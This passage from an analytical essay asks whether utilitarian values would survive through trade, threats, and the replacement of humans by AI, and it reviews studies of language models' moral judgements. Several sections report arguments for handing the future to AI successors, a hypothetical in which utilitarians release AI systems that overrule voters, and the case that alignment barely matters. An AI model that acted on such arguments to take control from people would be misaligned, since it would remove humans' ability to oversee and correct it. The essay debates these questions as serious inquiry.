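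If altruists survive but never become a majority, they may still get most of what they want through trade. The commenter on Barnett's post who made the hundredfold guess illustrated this with a case in which 10 per cent of people, weighted by wealth, want vast amounts of computing power for altruistic purposes, and the other 90 per cent compete for status. The status-seekers bid up the price of land on Earth and of the best-looking stars, but they have little use for computation, so the altruists can buy most of it cheaply.

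The altruists' share of computing power depends on how much the status-seekers spend on it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the status-seekers have 90 units of wealth and spend 2 per cent of it on computing, while the altruists have 10 units and spend it all. The altruists then pay for 10 of the 11.8 units spent and get 85 per cent of the computing power. If computing becomes fashionable and the status-seekers spend 20 per cent, the altruists get only 36 per cent. The man who proposed the illustration thought fashion could go either way, though he considered computation an unlikely status symbol.

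Forethought gives a larger example, in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want, because the first group doesn't need more than one galaxy. Groups can also trade if one cares more than the other about which galaxies it gets, or how soon it gets them. Sometimes a single outcome can satisfy both groups. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could agree to create minds with plenty of both. And if most people don't care much how digital minds are treated, a minority that does care could pay them to treat those minds kindly.

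Trade helps much less when both sides always want more. If a rich man wants as many shrines to himself as possible, he will bid for every galaxy, and a utilitarian with a tenth of the total wealth will get only about a tenth of the galaxies. Similar values may not help either. Two groups of hedonists who want different kinds of hedonium have nothing to offer each other, unless they can find a kind that both like.

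People with unlimited wants may become more common as everyone gets richer, because wants such as food can be fully met. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in a hundred is altruistic when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about a tenth of the people with unlimited wants of any kind. Altruists would do better if wealth made people generous, but the evidence that it does is weak so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

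### Enough for what?

Christiano contrasts a future that is good to live in because people pursue their own interests and bargain with one another with one that altruists make good on purpose. He thinks altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of resources. Self-interested people might live well, but they have little reason to create as many happy beings as they could, and they might use most of their resources to run machines that feel nothing.

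The formula from the first section can express this claim if *s*, the altruists' share of resources, replaces *p*. The altruists then contribute *st* and everyone else contributes (1 − *s*)*b*. If *s* is 0.01 and *t* is 0.5, the altruists contribute 0.005, which is more than everyone else contributes when *b* is below about 0.005. But the total is then less than 1 per cent of the best case, so a total utilitarian would have good reason to want more altruists.

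### Threats

Bargaining also exposes altruists to extortion. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to breed and torment vast numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. Whether he gives in or not, he is worse off by his own standards than he would be without Alice. Cosmopolitan utilitarians are especially easy to threaten, because they care about suffering wherever it happens and whoever feels it.

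Even a few executed threats could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources to create happiness and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If each unit used for threats does 100 times as much harm, through suffering, as a unit used for happiness does good, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe. Altruists who always gave in to threats and never made any could also lose most of their wealth, even if no one carried out a threat.

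A law against threats might solve the problem, but Forethought isn't sure that every group would agree to one or that it would last. Researchers have published little on threats, partly because people who learn about them may become more likely to make them, and Forethought says it has not studied the issue in depth either. This is a large gap in the case for trade, because a plan that depends on bargaining among groups with very different values has to account for groups that bargain by threatening harm.

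### Who gets to bargain?

Altruists also need some power before they can trade. If 1 per cent of people hold the right values and millions share power, some of the powerful will almost certainly hold those values. But if ten people picked at random have all the power, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them holds those values. Even in a democracy, a majority could ban what a minority wants. For example, voters who find hedonium repulsive might outlaw it even in galaxies they will never visit.

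Utilitarians may also do better by bargaining early. A modest fortune would give most people today nearly everything they want, so a bargain struck now could satisfy them with few resources. Once they are immensely rich, they may want to own more galaxies for the sake of owning them, and utilitarians would have to compete with them for every galaxy.

Arguments about convergence and trade made MacAskill more optimistic about the future. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put its expected value, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10 per cent after hearing some of the arguments, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent after studying them more closely. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, but an increase of at least fivefold is large for someone who already knew the subject well. He and Moorhouse think that trade among people who only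 partly agree is the most likely route to a mostly-great future, if such futures are as hard to reach as they believe. Someone who expects threats to be carried out often should choose a lower figure for the future's expected value, possibly a negative one.

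## Would AI systems, emulations or aliens that replaced humans share these values?

Patience and trade help only if somebody with power still holds the values. Barnett and Shah argued mostly about whether anybody would still hold them after AI systems took over from people, and they disagreed partly because they pictured different systems. Barnett calls an AI system unaligned if it doesn't share the preferences of the people who build or use it. He points out that most employees are unaligned in this sense, since they would need little pay if they wanted exactly what their employers want. Yet they usually cooperate and fit in with everyone else. He expects unaligned AI systems to be similar, since companies would train their products to behave agreeably even if every alignment researcher quit. Shah had imagined stranger systems, and said he might agree with Barnett about ones that people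 had shaped so thoroughly.

### Barnett's case for indifference

A total utilitarian might want AI systems to share human preferences because such systems could be more likely to be conscious or to want to create happy beings. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett finds both reasons weak.

He doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses are probably conscious, even though their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He infers that consciousness tends to arise in any sufficiently complicated mind. He adds that most theories explain consciousness as a way of processing information, which a computer could presumably do as well as a brain.

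Christiano warns against thinking of AI systems as children who will fill the universe with their own strange kind of art. He thinks comparing them to companies would be just as accurate, in which case the future might belong to an "automated PepsiCo" pursuing its equivalent of profit. Barnett replies that even an automated PepsiCo could be conscious and enjoy its success.

Barnett observes that humans seldom want to create happy beings. Apart from having children, which they do less and less, people mostly bring conscious creatures into existence to use them, for example as meat. The common wish to keep wild places natural could also stop people from building data centres that run huge numbers of happy minds. AI systems that learn from human writing would pick up human ideas about what is good, but might not pick up this attachment to wilderness. Barnett concludes that alignment may make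 little difference to a total utilitarian. He puts the chance that alignment work does harm by utilitarian standards at over 30 per cent, though he generally supports it because it would help people alive today.

### A million possible values

Shah thought it would be "pretty wild" if unaligned AI systems served utilitarian values better than humans do, since we know that some humans are utilitarians and don't know what the AI systems would want. He illustrated this with a toy model in which someone with human moral concepts could have any of a million values, one of which is Shah's own. Humanity holds a random selection of these values that includes his, and gives each equal weight. Unaligned AI systems hold another random selection.

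In Shah's example, his values have a weight of 1/1,000 among humans, and aligned AI systems would give them the same weight. If unaligned systems hold *S* values, the chance that Shah's are among them is *S*/1,000,000, and in that case their weight is 1/*S*. The expected weight is

(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000,

however many values the systems hold. By Shah's standards, keeping humanity's values is therefore a thousand times better than drawing new ones.

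Real AI systems might copy some of humanity's values and get the rest elsewhere. Let *r* be the fraction of their values that they copy, *h* the weight of a particular value among humans, and *q* its expected weight in a fresh draw. Its expected weight among the AI systems is then

*w* = *rh* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

If they copy only 1 per cent, Shah's values get about eleven times as much weight as in a completely fresh draw, but still only about a ninetieth of their weight among humans.

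Training on human text may not raise *r* much. Shah's million values are already limited to those that fit human moral concepts, so an AI system that learns the concepts could still end up with any of them. A con artist may understand kindness very well and use that understanding to cheat kind people. Barnett accepts that a system could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences, but he thinks the concepts would influence its preferences.

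Under the formula, copying helps a value only if *h* is greater than *q*, so Shah's conclusion reverses when *h* is smaller. Suppose "utilitarian" refers to a family of values that has 1 per cent of the weight among humans but makes up 5 per cent of the million. A fresh draw would then give the family five times its present weight on average, and the more the AI systems copied from humans, the worse they would be by utilitarian standards.

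If humanity's thousand values were a random sample and ten of them were utilitarian, the best guess would be that about 1 per cent of the million were utilitarian too. Replacing humans would then be no loss to utilitarians on average. This is roughly Barnett's view, put in terms of Shah's model. But human values aren't independent draws. If ten families in a village of a thousand kept racing pigeons, you wouldn't conclude that 1 per cent of families everywhere did, because those ten may all have picked up the hobby from one enthusiast. All human utilitarians have human bodies and human emotions, and if those made them utilitarians, we have in effect observed only one case.

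It also matters how many different values the AI systems hold. With *q* at 1 per cent, a population of AI systems with a thousand independent values would almost certainly include some utilitarians. If all the systems were copies of one system, there would be a 99 per cent chance of no utilitarians. The expected weight of utilitarian values is the same in both cases, but a minority can often gain more than its share by trading with the rest, so a utilitarian has reason to prefer the varied population.

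### Why are any humans utilitarians?

The best way to estimate *q* for AI systems would be to find out what makes some humans utilitarians and whether the same causes would be present in AI systems. Shah suggests the causes may be pleasure, pain and empathy.

Barnett expects AI systems to have at least cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others feel, because it is useful to almost anyone. He thinks they might lack affective empathy, which means sharing those feelings. But he doubts this matters much, because utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, to be more common among autistic people, whom he describes as having less affective empathy. In the psychological survey discussed earlier, however, people with more sympathy scored higher on impartial beneficence.

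Shah objected that nearly all humans have some affective empathy, so comparing people who have more with people who have less can't show what happens when there is none. Among sighted people, those with sharper eyesight may be no more likely to become painters, but it would be a mistake to expect as many painters among people born blind. Barnett said real observations should count for more than intuitions. Shah thought observations of humans were useless for minds so different from ours, and that his intuitions, though unreliable, would do better.

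Shah is right about this inference. However, he also argued that affective empathy is too specific a trait to expect in AI systems without a positive reason, and there may be one. Human writing is full of people who are moved by each other's feelings, and a system that learns to continue such writing could acquire something similar, or it could learn to describe sympathy convincingly without having any.

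### Would AI systems feel pleasure and pain?

Shah is less sure than Barnett that AI systems would share these values, mainly because of how they learn. Pain helps an animal learn while it acts, as when a child touches a stove and pulls her hand away. Evolution had to fit learning and thinking into the same brain. But engineers train most AI systems by gradient descent, in which a separate procedure measures the system's error and adjusts its internal connections to reduce it. The system never receives the error as an input, so Shah doesn't see how the system could feel it. He put the chance at perhaps 20 per cent that pleasure and pain solve a problem only evolved minds have, and called the number "very made-up".

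Shah's argument makes the octopus weaker evidence than it first seems. Octopuses and humans evolved intelligence separately, but both have bodies to protect and must learn from their injuries. They show that consciousness may be common among clever animals, but they are weak evidence about minds that never had to protect a body. Barnett expects robots to face some of the same pressures as animals, and Shah's argument wouldn't apply to any robots built to learn continuously from damage.

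A sceptic can also question how much behaviour shows about what matters morally. Suppose what matters is whether a creature thinks "I sneezed" after sneezing. A dog sneezes for the same reasons we do, but its sneeze is no evidence that it has that thought. Likewise, an AI system might avoid damage as skilfully as an animal but lack whatever further process makes the animal's injury hurt.

Recent evidence doesn't settle whether AI systems feel anything. The AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports emerging signs that AI models behave as if they experience pain and pleasure, and says experts now take the possibility of AI sentience seriously, though nobody has conclusive proof. Because the models learned from text by people who do feel pain, we would expect some of this behaviour even if the models felt nothing.

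AI systems could be at least as good as humans in expectation even if we were unsure whether they were conscious. Suppose they were only 70 per cent likely to be conscious but, if conscious, would get one and a half times as much pleasure as humans from a unit of energy. Their expected pleasure per unit of energy would then be 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05, times that of humans. Barnett thinks such efficiency is plausible because engineers could make digital minds very compact. Shah agreed, but said it had no bearing on whether AI systems would be utilitarians. A mind could be capable of immense pleasure without caring about the pleasure of others.

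Shah tested some of Barnett's other arguments by reversing them. Barnett had said that AI systems might lack humans' anti-utilitarian intuitions. Shah replied that they might equally lack our utilitarian ones, and that an agent with neither isn't a utilitarian. Barnett had also suggested that AI systems might care more than humans about reproducing. Shah thought they would more likely care less, since a large majority of humans have at least one child. Barnett answered that the arguments and their reversals weren't really symmetrical, but he didn't explain why.

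By the end of the exchange, Barnett accepted that there were weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than unaligned AI. He remarked that if Shah was only about 60 per cent confident that humans would be more utilitarian, they more or less agreed. But the size of the difference matters as well as its probability. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI systems would be a thousandth as utilitarian as humans and a 40 per cent chance that they would be twice as utilitarian. The average is then about 0.8 times the human level. If the 40 per cent chance is instead that they would be ten times as utilitarian, the average is about 4 times the human level. Neither Barnett nor Shah estimated how large the difference might be in each direction.

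### On purpose or by accident

Ryan Greenblatt, who made the hundredfold guess above, thought Barnett was wrong about where value would come from. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on comfort and pleasure for themselves and their families. Whether the AI systems serving them are conscious would depend on which designs do the work at the lowest cost. Unaligned systems would face similar costs in producing whatever they wanted, so Barnett sees no reason to expect their economy to produce less consciousness as a by-product.

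Greenblatt expects by-products to be almost irrelevant, because he thinks only a tiny fraction of computing power will go to economic production and that minds designed for work will be far less valuable per unit of computing than minds designed to have good lives. Barnett objected that a selfish being who gives itself intense pleasure adds just as much to the total as an altruist who gives the same pleasure to someone else. Greenblatt accepted this but, like Christiano, expects selfish beings to create far fewer happy minds than altruists would. He also doubts that AI systems built by current methods would want pleasant experiences for themselves, since he expects them to care about causing certain outcomes in the world.

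The previous section's formula, with *t* set to 1, helps to compare their views. The total is *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*, where *s* is now the share of resources that successors deliberately spend on good experience. Suppose *s* is 1 per cent for humans and 0.1 per cent for AI systems. If *b* is 0.0001, as Greenblatt might expect, the AI future is worth about a ninth of the human one. If *b* is 0.1, the AI future is only about 7 per cent worse. So Barnett's indifference is reasonable if ordinary economic life produces a lot of happiness, but if it doesn't, acting on that indifference could lose most of the future's value.

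Greenblatt guessed that, by his own standards, a future controlled by other humans would achieve 5 to 20 per cent of the possible value, and one controlled by unaligned AI systems 1 to 5 per cent. He prefers human control because he expects humans who reflect carefully to move towards views like his, while current training might give AI systems complicated, distorted values that happen to exclude what he cares about.

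Barnett asked why Greenblatt would trust other humans to reflect on his behalf but not AI systems that might reach the same conclusions. He suspected that many people treat the human species as the source of nearly all value and then look for reasons to justify that view. Greenblatt could answer that he trusts humans only because he expects to agree with them, and would trust an AI system for the same reason. But the evidence on philosophers suggests that neither of them has much basis for predicting what anyone will think after a million years. Greenblatt also said that if he shared Barnett's expectations about how humans would use their resources, he would campaign for humanity to give most of those resources to an AI successor with carefully chosen moral views.

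### Children, emulations and aliens

Barnett compared replacement by AI to the arrival of a new human generation, and Shah answered that children would share more of his background than AI would. But even small losses of values between human generations accumulate. If each generation copies 90 per cent of the previous one's values and draws the rest afresh, the share inherited from the first generation falls to 35 per cent after ten generations and 0.5 per cent after fifty. An AI system that copied only 5 per cent of the first generation's values, then kept them perfectly, would retain more of them than humans did by the 29th generation, or in less than 900 years.

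This is the best support for Barnett's comparison, but it leaves out a difference between the two draws. Humans who abandon their parents' values will still feel pain and mind when their friends are hurt. If such feelings produce utilitarians, new generations will keep including some, just as Chinese, Indian and English thinkers reached utilitarian ideas separately. *q* would then be higher for humans than for minds without those feelings. Shah also expects people to choose future values much more deliberately once AI speeds up technological change, which could end the gradual loss.

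Barnett thought that anyone who feared generational change should try to keep today's people alive. Shah said that spreading one's values would be far better. If an eighty-year-old utilitarian persuades a dozen students, and they remember what she taught them, she has done more for her cause than she could by living to 130.

Barnett then asked about humans who edit their genes, humans who become emulations, and a conscious alien species of human-level intelligence that arrives through a portal. The first two didn't trouble Shah, and in response to them he said that such values aren't fragile. The aliens worried him more than unaligned AI systems of human-level intelligence would, because people would have less control over the aliens, but less than superintelligent AI would. His ranking depends on both what the newcomers want and their ability to get it.

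Gene editing could change what causes people to hold these values without at first changing the opinions they state. Parents might, out of kindness, choose children who are less anxious and less easily upset. If distress at other people's pain helps make people impartial, their grandchildren might still agree that suffering is bad but do less about it. Parents could just as easily choose more sympathetic children, in which case Shah's confidence would be justified.

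Emulations would start with nearly all of the values of the people they copied. For a hedonist, the danger is that they might not be conscious. An emulated utilitarian who felt nothing would still say she was happy, and would fill a galaxy with others who said the same. Her values would have survived but created no happiness, because she and her successors were wrong about which systems have experiences. Unaligned AI systems that don't care about experience would be less likely to make that mistake out of loyalty to their own kind of mind.

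Aliens would probably have evolved, so they are more likely than AI systems to feel pain, but they may not care about anyone else's. Human concern for strangers might depend on an unusual combination of circumstances. Our ancestors needed help from people outside their families, they couldn't calculate exactly which acts of kindness would benefit them, and they became powerful before natural selection had time to make their kindness more selective. Members of a species that lived in vast families, like ants, might be devoted to their relatives and indifferent to everyone else. We know of only one species that has built a technological civilisation, so we can't tell how common our circumstances were.

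### Cosmopolitans who don't want to be replaced

A cosmopolitan can consistently want beings with human values to run the universe, because counting everyone's experiences equally doesn't require being equally happy with whatever anyone wants. Some people think this is inconsistent, and Barnett comes close to that view when he says that favouring the human species is a form of discrimination. But suppose antlike aliens are clearing a planet of its gentle, intelligent otters to make room for nests. A cosmopolitan tries to stop them because she cares about the otters' welfare as well as the aliens'. If she averaged her values with the aliens', she would care less about the otters.

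She also can't assume that the aliens will return her concern. She might always wish them well while they stayed peaceful only because she was well armed. Her concern for them is still impartial, even if only humans ever feel it, just as someone born in one country can want justice for people in every country. So she has a cosmopolitan reason to prefer human successors if they are more likely than other successors to be cosmopolitans. She would give up that preference if she learned that AI systems cared more about everyone's happiness than humans do.

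Other people welcome replacement for different reasons. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who thinks the light of human understanding "can go on without meat humans" and that we should not resist succession. AI Frontiers counts him among the accelerationists, who want as much intelligence and complexity as possible and often argue that more intelligent beings will prevail through natural selection. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution.

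A hedonist has little reason to join them, because she places no value on intelligence by itself. She could consider Sutton's future excellent if consciousness continues. But the prediction that more intelligent beings will win doesn't show that it will, since the competition described in the previous section ended with clever machines and no conscious minds.

### The charge that utilitarians endanger humanity

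In September 2026, AI Frontiers published an essay attacking utilitarians. It argues that if AI systems could turn electricity into pleasure far more efficiently than humans, a total utilitarian would want them to have the resources. It describes utilitarians as more dangerous than accelerationists because utilitarians are more common among the leaders of AI development and their view sounds compassionate. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and praises it as well informed.

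The paper has only weak evidence of how many people would accept human extinction. It cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept it because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think AI would be fitter to survive. It also lists personal and professional ties between effective altruism and people at AI companies, but says that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

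The essay's argument about trade-offs is stronger. It describes a proposal by Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman in which extremely happy AI systems get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. This would protect everyone while taking little from the AI systems, as long as humans are sure to get their share. But a safety measure might cut the risk of human extinction by 5 percentage points while reducing the total happiness of AI systems by 1 per cent. If a unit of resources produces the same happiness whoever has it, the humans' extra safety is worth 5 per cent of 0.01 per cent, or 0.0005 per cent of the total, so a strict total utilitarian would reject the measure, even though most people would insist on it.

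In another example in the essay, voters decide to keep humans in control of society, but utilitarians release AI systems that can overrule them. A rough utilitarian, who won't harm some people for the greater good, could refuse to release such systems. Barnett's own position also allows for protecting people. He thinks extinction would be terrible, even if the AI systems that followed were just as valuable, because it would kill everyone alive at the time.

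Readers on the forum replied that a utilitarian who wants happy successors still has to solve the alignment problem, since AI systems with arbitrary goals won't pursue anyone's wellbeing. This is Shah's argument again. It gives utilitarians a selfless reason to be cautious, but it convinces only people who expect such systems to produce little happiness as a by-product. Another reader complained that the essay treats an unwelcome conclusion as a refutation. Impartiality also required slave owners to free their slaves, a conclusion they found unwelcome.

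AI Frontiers recommends a different ethical theory, eigenism, which Hendrycks (2026) developed in *Eigenism* partly to work out what an AI system has reason to care about when it can be copied or merged. Under eigenism, you care about others in proportion to how closely connected or similar they are to you. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, an earlier critique, objects that this would give you more reason to help a stranger who shared your favourite colour than one who didn't. On its reading of Hendrycks's figures, which he calls illustrative, your interests count about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger's, and so 45 times as much as the same interests in eight billion such strangers combined.

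An eigenist would have a reason to keep humans in charge, but adopting eigenism would mean giving up cosmopolitan values. Shah also prefers successors who are similar to him, but he uses similarity as evidence that they will care about the right things. If a very strange AI system turned out to care about everyone's happiness, Shah could be glad he was wrong, whereas an eigenist would still object to its strangeness.

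### Waiting before handing over

One participant in Barnett's discussion suggested that total utilitarians should support alignment, and perhaps a pause, to keep their options open. Humans could hand over control later if AI systems turned out to be happy and deserving, but they couldn't take back control they had already lost if the systems turned out to feel nothing.

Barnett said that waiting isn't neutral, because the people who wait will die and another generation will decide. Waiting is also valuable only if those in charge by then would act on what had been learned. Suppose researchers prove a century from now that a certain kind of AI system could be far happier than humans. A utilitarian government might give those systems most of the galaxies, but a government that cared mainly about its own citizens could keep the galaxies despite the proof.

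## What do the values of today's language models show?

In his exchange with Shah, Barnett guessed that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average human "in a meaningful sense". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a language model, a program that learns to predict text from a large amount of human writing and can then answer questions. Anyone can ask a language model what to do about a runaway trolley and compare its answer with people's answers.

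Whether Barnett was right depends on which part of utilitarianism he meant. Among the public, impartial beneficence is largely unrelated to willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Language models differ from people on both traits, in opposite directions.

### Are models more utilitarian than people?

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. They asked the models either to give advice or to answer as a participant would. Some dilemmas, such as whether to keep watering a lawn during a drought, set a person's own interests against the common good. In others, a moral rule conflicted with the action that would do the most good.

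When self-interest was at stake, Cheung and colleagues found that the models were more altruistic than the people. This is the best support for Barnett's guess, because altruism is closer to cosmopolitan values than willingness to harm is. But a model loses nothing by recommending that everyone save water, since it has no lawn to water. And someone who cares about her town may still care very little about foreigners or chickens.

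When a rule was at stake, the models usually favoured doing nothing over acting, and this omission bias was stronger than people's. A utilitarian thinks it makes no difference in itself whether harm comes from acting or from standing by. On this point the models were further from utilitarianism than the average American, even though they were more generous.

A second study, with 490 people, confirmed the omission bias and found a stranger one. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever "no" happened to mean, while people did not. Suppose a model says yes 30 per cent of the time to "Should Ann break her promise?" and 20 per cent of the time to "Should Ann keep her promise?" By the first question, it favours breaking the promise 30 per cent of the time. By the second, it favours breaking it 80 per cent of the time. A researcher who used only one wording would conclude that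 the model was strict about promises, or that it hardly cared about them. (These percentages are invented.)

GPT-4 looks more utilitarian in simpler cases. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave four models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Like people, GPT-4 generally favoured saving more lives and put humans before pets, but the models' preferences tended to be more uncompromising than people's. A utilitarian would usually save the larger number too, and might save a human before a pet because the human has more good years ahead. Someone who cares only about humans would also put the human first.

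In another experiment, GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers to trolley-style dilemmas even when instructed to decide on deontological grounds. GPT-3.5, an older model, often refused to decide. The later o3-mini followed the deontological instruction but did not weigh deontological and utilitarian concerns against each other when told to. The same company released all three models within about two years, so whatever made GPT-4 so utilitarian in these dilemmas did not carry over reliably to its successors.

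Other models do not lean consistently in either direction. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on twelve scenarios that nearly 1,700 Iranians had answered in earlier studies. In one, a hospital director can save five patients by taking her own son off a ventilator. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some scenarios and deontological answers to others. With only twelve scenarios, it is hard to tell whether the models were responding to morally important differences or to details of the wording.

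The wording of a question can greatly affect a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld". Labels should make no difference to a moral judgement, so this is a more basic problem than the order effects that psychologists find in humans. The order of two dilemmas at least changes what a person has just been thinking about.

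So Barnett's guess was right about trolley problems, and roughly right if he meant that GPT-4 would recommend more altruism than most people practise. If he meant that GPT-4 consistently applied utilitarian principles, his guess was wrong or at least unproven.

### When models talk to one another

If reflection led minds of every kind towards utilitarianism, we might expect models to become more utilitarian when they discussed a dilemma. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies. Each copy rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7. The groups held discussions of six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus. Each copy then gave a private rating.

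In personal dilemmas, where someone has to harm another person directly, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable than models working alone did. On average, the odds of a copy giving a rating above any given point on the scale were about 81 per cent higher in a group. If a model working alone rated 20 per cent of such actions above 4, the same model in a group would rate about 31 per cent of them above 4. In impersonal dilemmas, such as those where someone only has to pull a switch, discussion made no significant difference.

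Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in groups pay more attention to consequences, without caring less about moral rules. The models changed in different ways. GPT-4.1's groups became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best results. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, Llama 3.3's groups became more accepting of decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which conflicts with utilitarianism.

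They also gave the models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, the questionnaire that separates impartial beneficence from instrumental harm. These are the changes they list between working alone and working in a group, where a positive number should mean more agreement in the group:

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
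| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

Five of the six models became significantly more willing to harm some people for the greater good. Impartial beneficence changed significantly in only three models, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ, and it fell in all three. Yet Keshmirian and colleagues write that it rose significantly when they combined all the models, and they treat greater impartiality as one explanation of their results.

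They can't both be right. The signs in the first column may be reversed, since elsewhere the paper describes a change of −0.363 in QwQ's answers as a boost to utilitarian reasoning. Discussion made three of the models more impartial if the signs are reversed, and less impartial if they are correct. The rise in willingness to harm is more reliable because it fits the results from the personal dilemmas. The first column is the important one for cosmopolitan values, but we can't yet tell whether it shows a rise or a fall in impartiality.

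The printed example of a discussion doesn't look much like reflection either. In the story, an enemy doctor tells a parent to hand over one of two children for fatal experiments, or he will take both. The first copy rates handing over one child at 2, on a scale where 7 means completely acceptable. The second praises its analysis and says 3, and the ratings then climb to 6. One copy calls the choice an act of "moral resilience", and both repeat the phrase for the rest of the discussion, thanking each other for their insights and raising hardly any new considerations. In private, the first copy raises its rating to 7.

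The copies seem to have moved toward a high rating because each treated the other's agreement as a reason to go a little further. Someone could defend a high rating because refusing would lead to both children's deaths, but the copies had that information from the start, so it probably doesn't explain why they moved. The experiment also can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of length, because the models working alone wrote a single answer while the groups wrote for six rounds. A model that argued with itself for six rounds might have reached the same rating.

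### Do models have consistent preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that language models have values, even if they sometimes change their answers when an option gets a new label, and that more capable models have more coherent values. It describes a way to test whether a model's choices between outcomes fit a utility function, which scores every outcome so that the model tends to choose the one with the higher score.

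A common way to fit such scores assumes that the chance of choosing outcome *A* over outcome *B* is

1/(1 + e^(−(*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)))),

where *u* is an outcome's score. Suppose a model chooses *A* over *B* 73 per cent of the time, and *B* over *C* 73 per cent of the time. The formula then puts *A* one point above *B*, and *B* one point above *C*. It predicts that the model will choose *A* over *C* about 88 per cent of the time. If the model does so, and does as well with hundreds of other pairs, its choices are coherent. If it usually chooses *C* over *A*, no set of scores will fit.

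*Utility Engineering* also looks at whether models have the expected utility property. A model has it if the score it gives a gamble is the average of the scores it gives the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For such a model, an even chance of saving 100 people or nobody should score halfway between saving 100 people and saving nobody.

These findings are compatible with those of Oh and Demberg. If a model favours whichever option comes first, a researcher can ask every question in both orders and average the answers. The bias cancels out, and a stable preference may remain. But a model in use gets most questions only once and in one wording, so the bias may determine what it does.

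Coherent preferences can be for anything, even for rivers to run straight. To find out whether a model is cosmopolitan, we have to look at how it trades off benefits to different people. If it is indifferent between saving one person from country X and three from country Y, it gives the person from X three times the weight of each person from Y. A cosmopolitan would give them equal weight, unless she had reason to think that one of them would benefit more from being saved.

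It is hard to tell how a model interpreted a question. GPT-4o mini, for example, was asked to choose between getting $30 and having an anonymous Muslim saved from a terminal illness. A critic who read the model's explanations of its choice found no sign that it understood that the person would go unsaved if it took the money. It seemed to treat the options as two pieces of news about events it couldn't affect. On that reading, its answer isn't evidence of how much it values a Muslim's life. You might be more pleased to hear that you had won $30 than that a stranger had recovered from an illness, since people recover every day, and still give up the $30 at once to save someone.

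Questions that set humans against AI systems are also hard to interpret. A model that gave an AI system's welfare the same weight as a human's might be impartial, or it might favour its own kind. Asking it about pigs or aliens as well might help distinguish the two.

There is better evidence that models are not impartial between humans. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using four dilemmas that varied people's protected attributes, such as race or sex. Every model showed significant biases, which depended on the model and on whether the dilemma was about protecting or harming someone. The open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly. A utilitarian could favour people who are worse off, because they often gain more from the same help. But she would give someone's welfare the same weight whether the question was about protecting or harming them.

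Models can also contradict themselves while apparently reasoning as utilitarians. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives an example in which a model approves of a library service's decision because it gives everyone equal access to the internet and to educational resources. In another answer, the model says that giving the money to the busiest branches could be justified because more people would benefit, but it also calls attending to every branch more equitable. A careful utilitarian could support either policy, but she would first compare how much good another computer would do in a busy branch and in a quiet one, and then apply her conclusion consistently.

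### How training gives models their values

Models get their values in stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in text, much of it from the internet. It also learns a lot about morality, because people often write about right and wrong. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could read moral categories, such as care and fairness, from the activity in a model's middle layers. This suggests that a model can pick up moral concepts without anyone deliberately teaching them.

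Learning the concepts doesn't give a model any particular values. A model that has only been pre-trained will continue a sermon or a racist pamphlet equally well.

Developers then train the model to behave well. They may have people write examples of ideal conversations for it to imitate, or reward it for answers that people prefer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also writes a set of principles, called a constitution, and trains the model to correct its own answers by them. Companies do this because customers want a helpful assistant, and telling people to save water in a drought is helpful.

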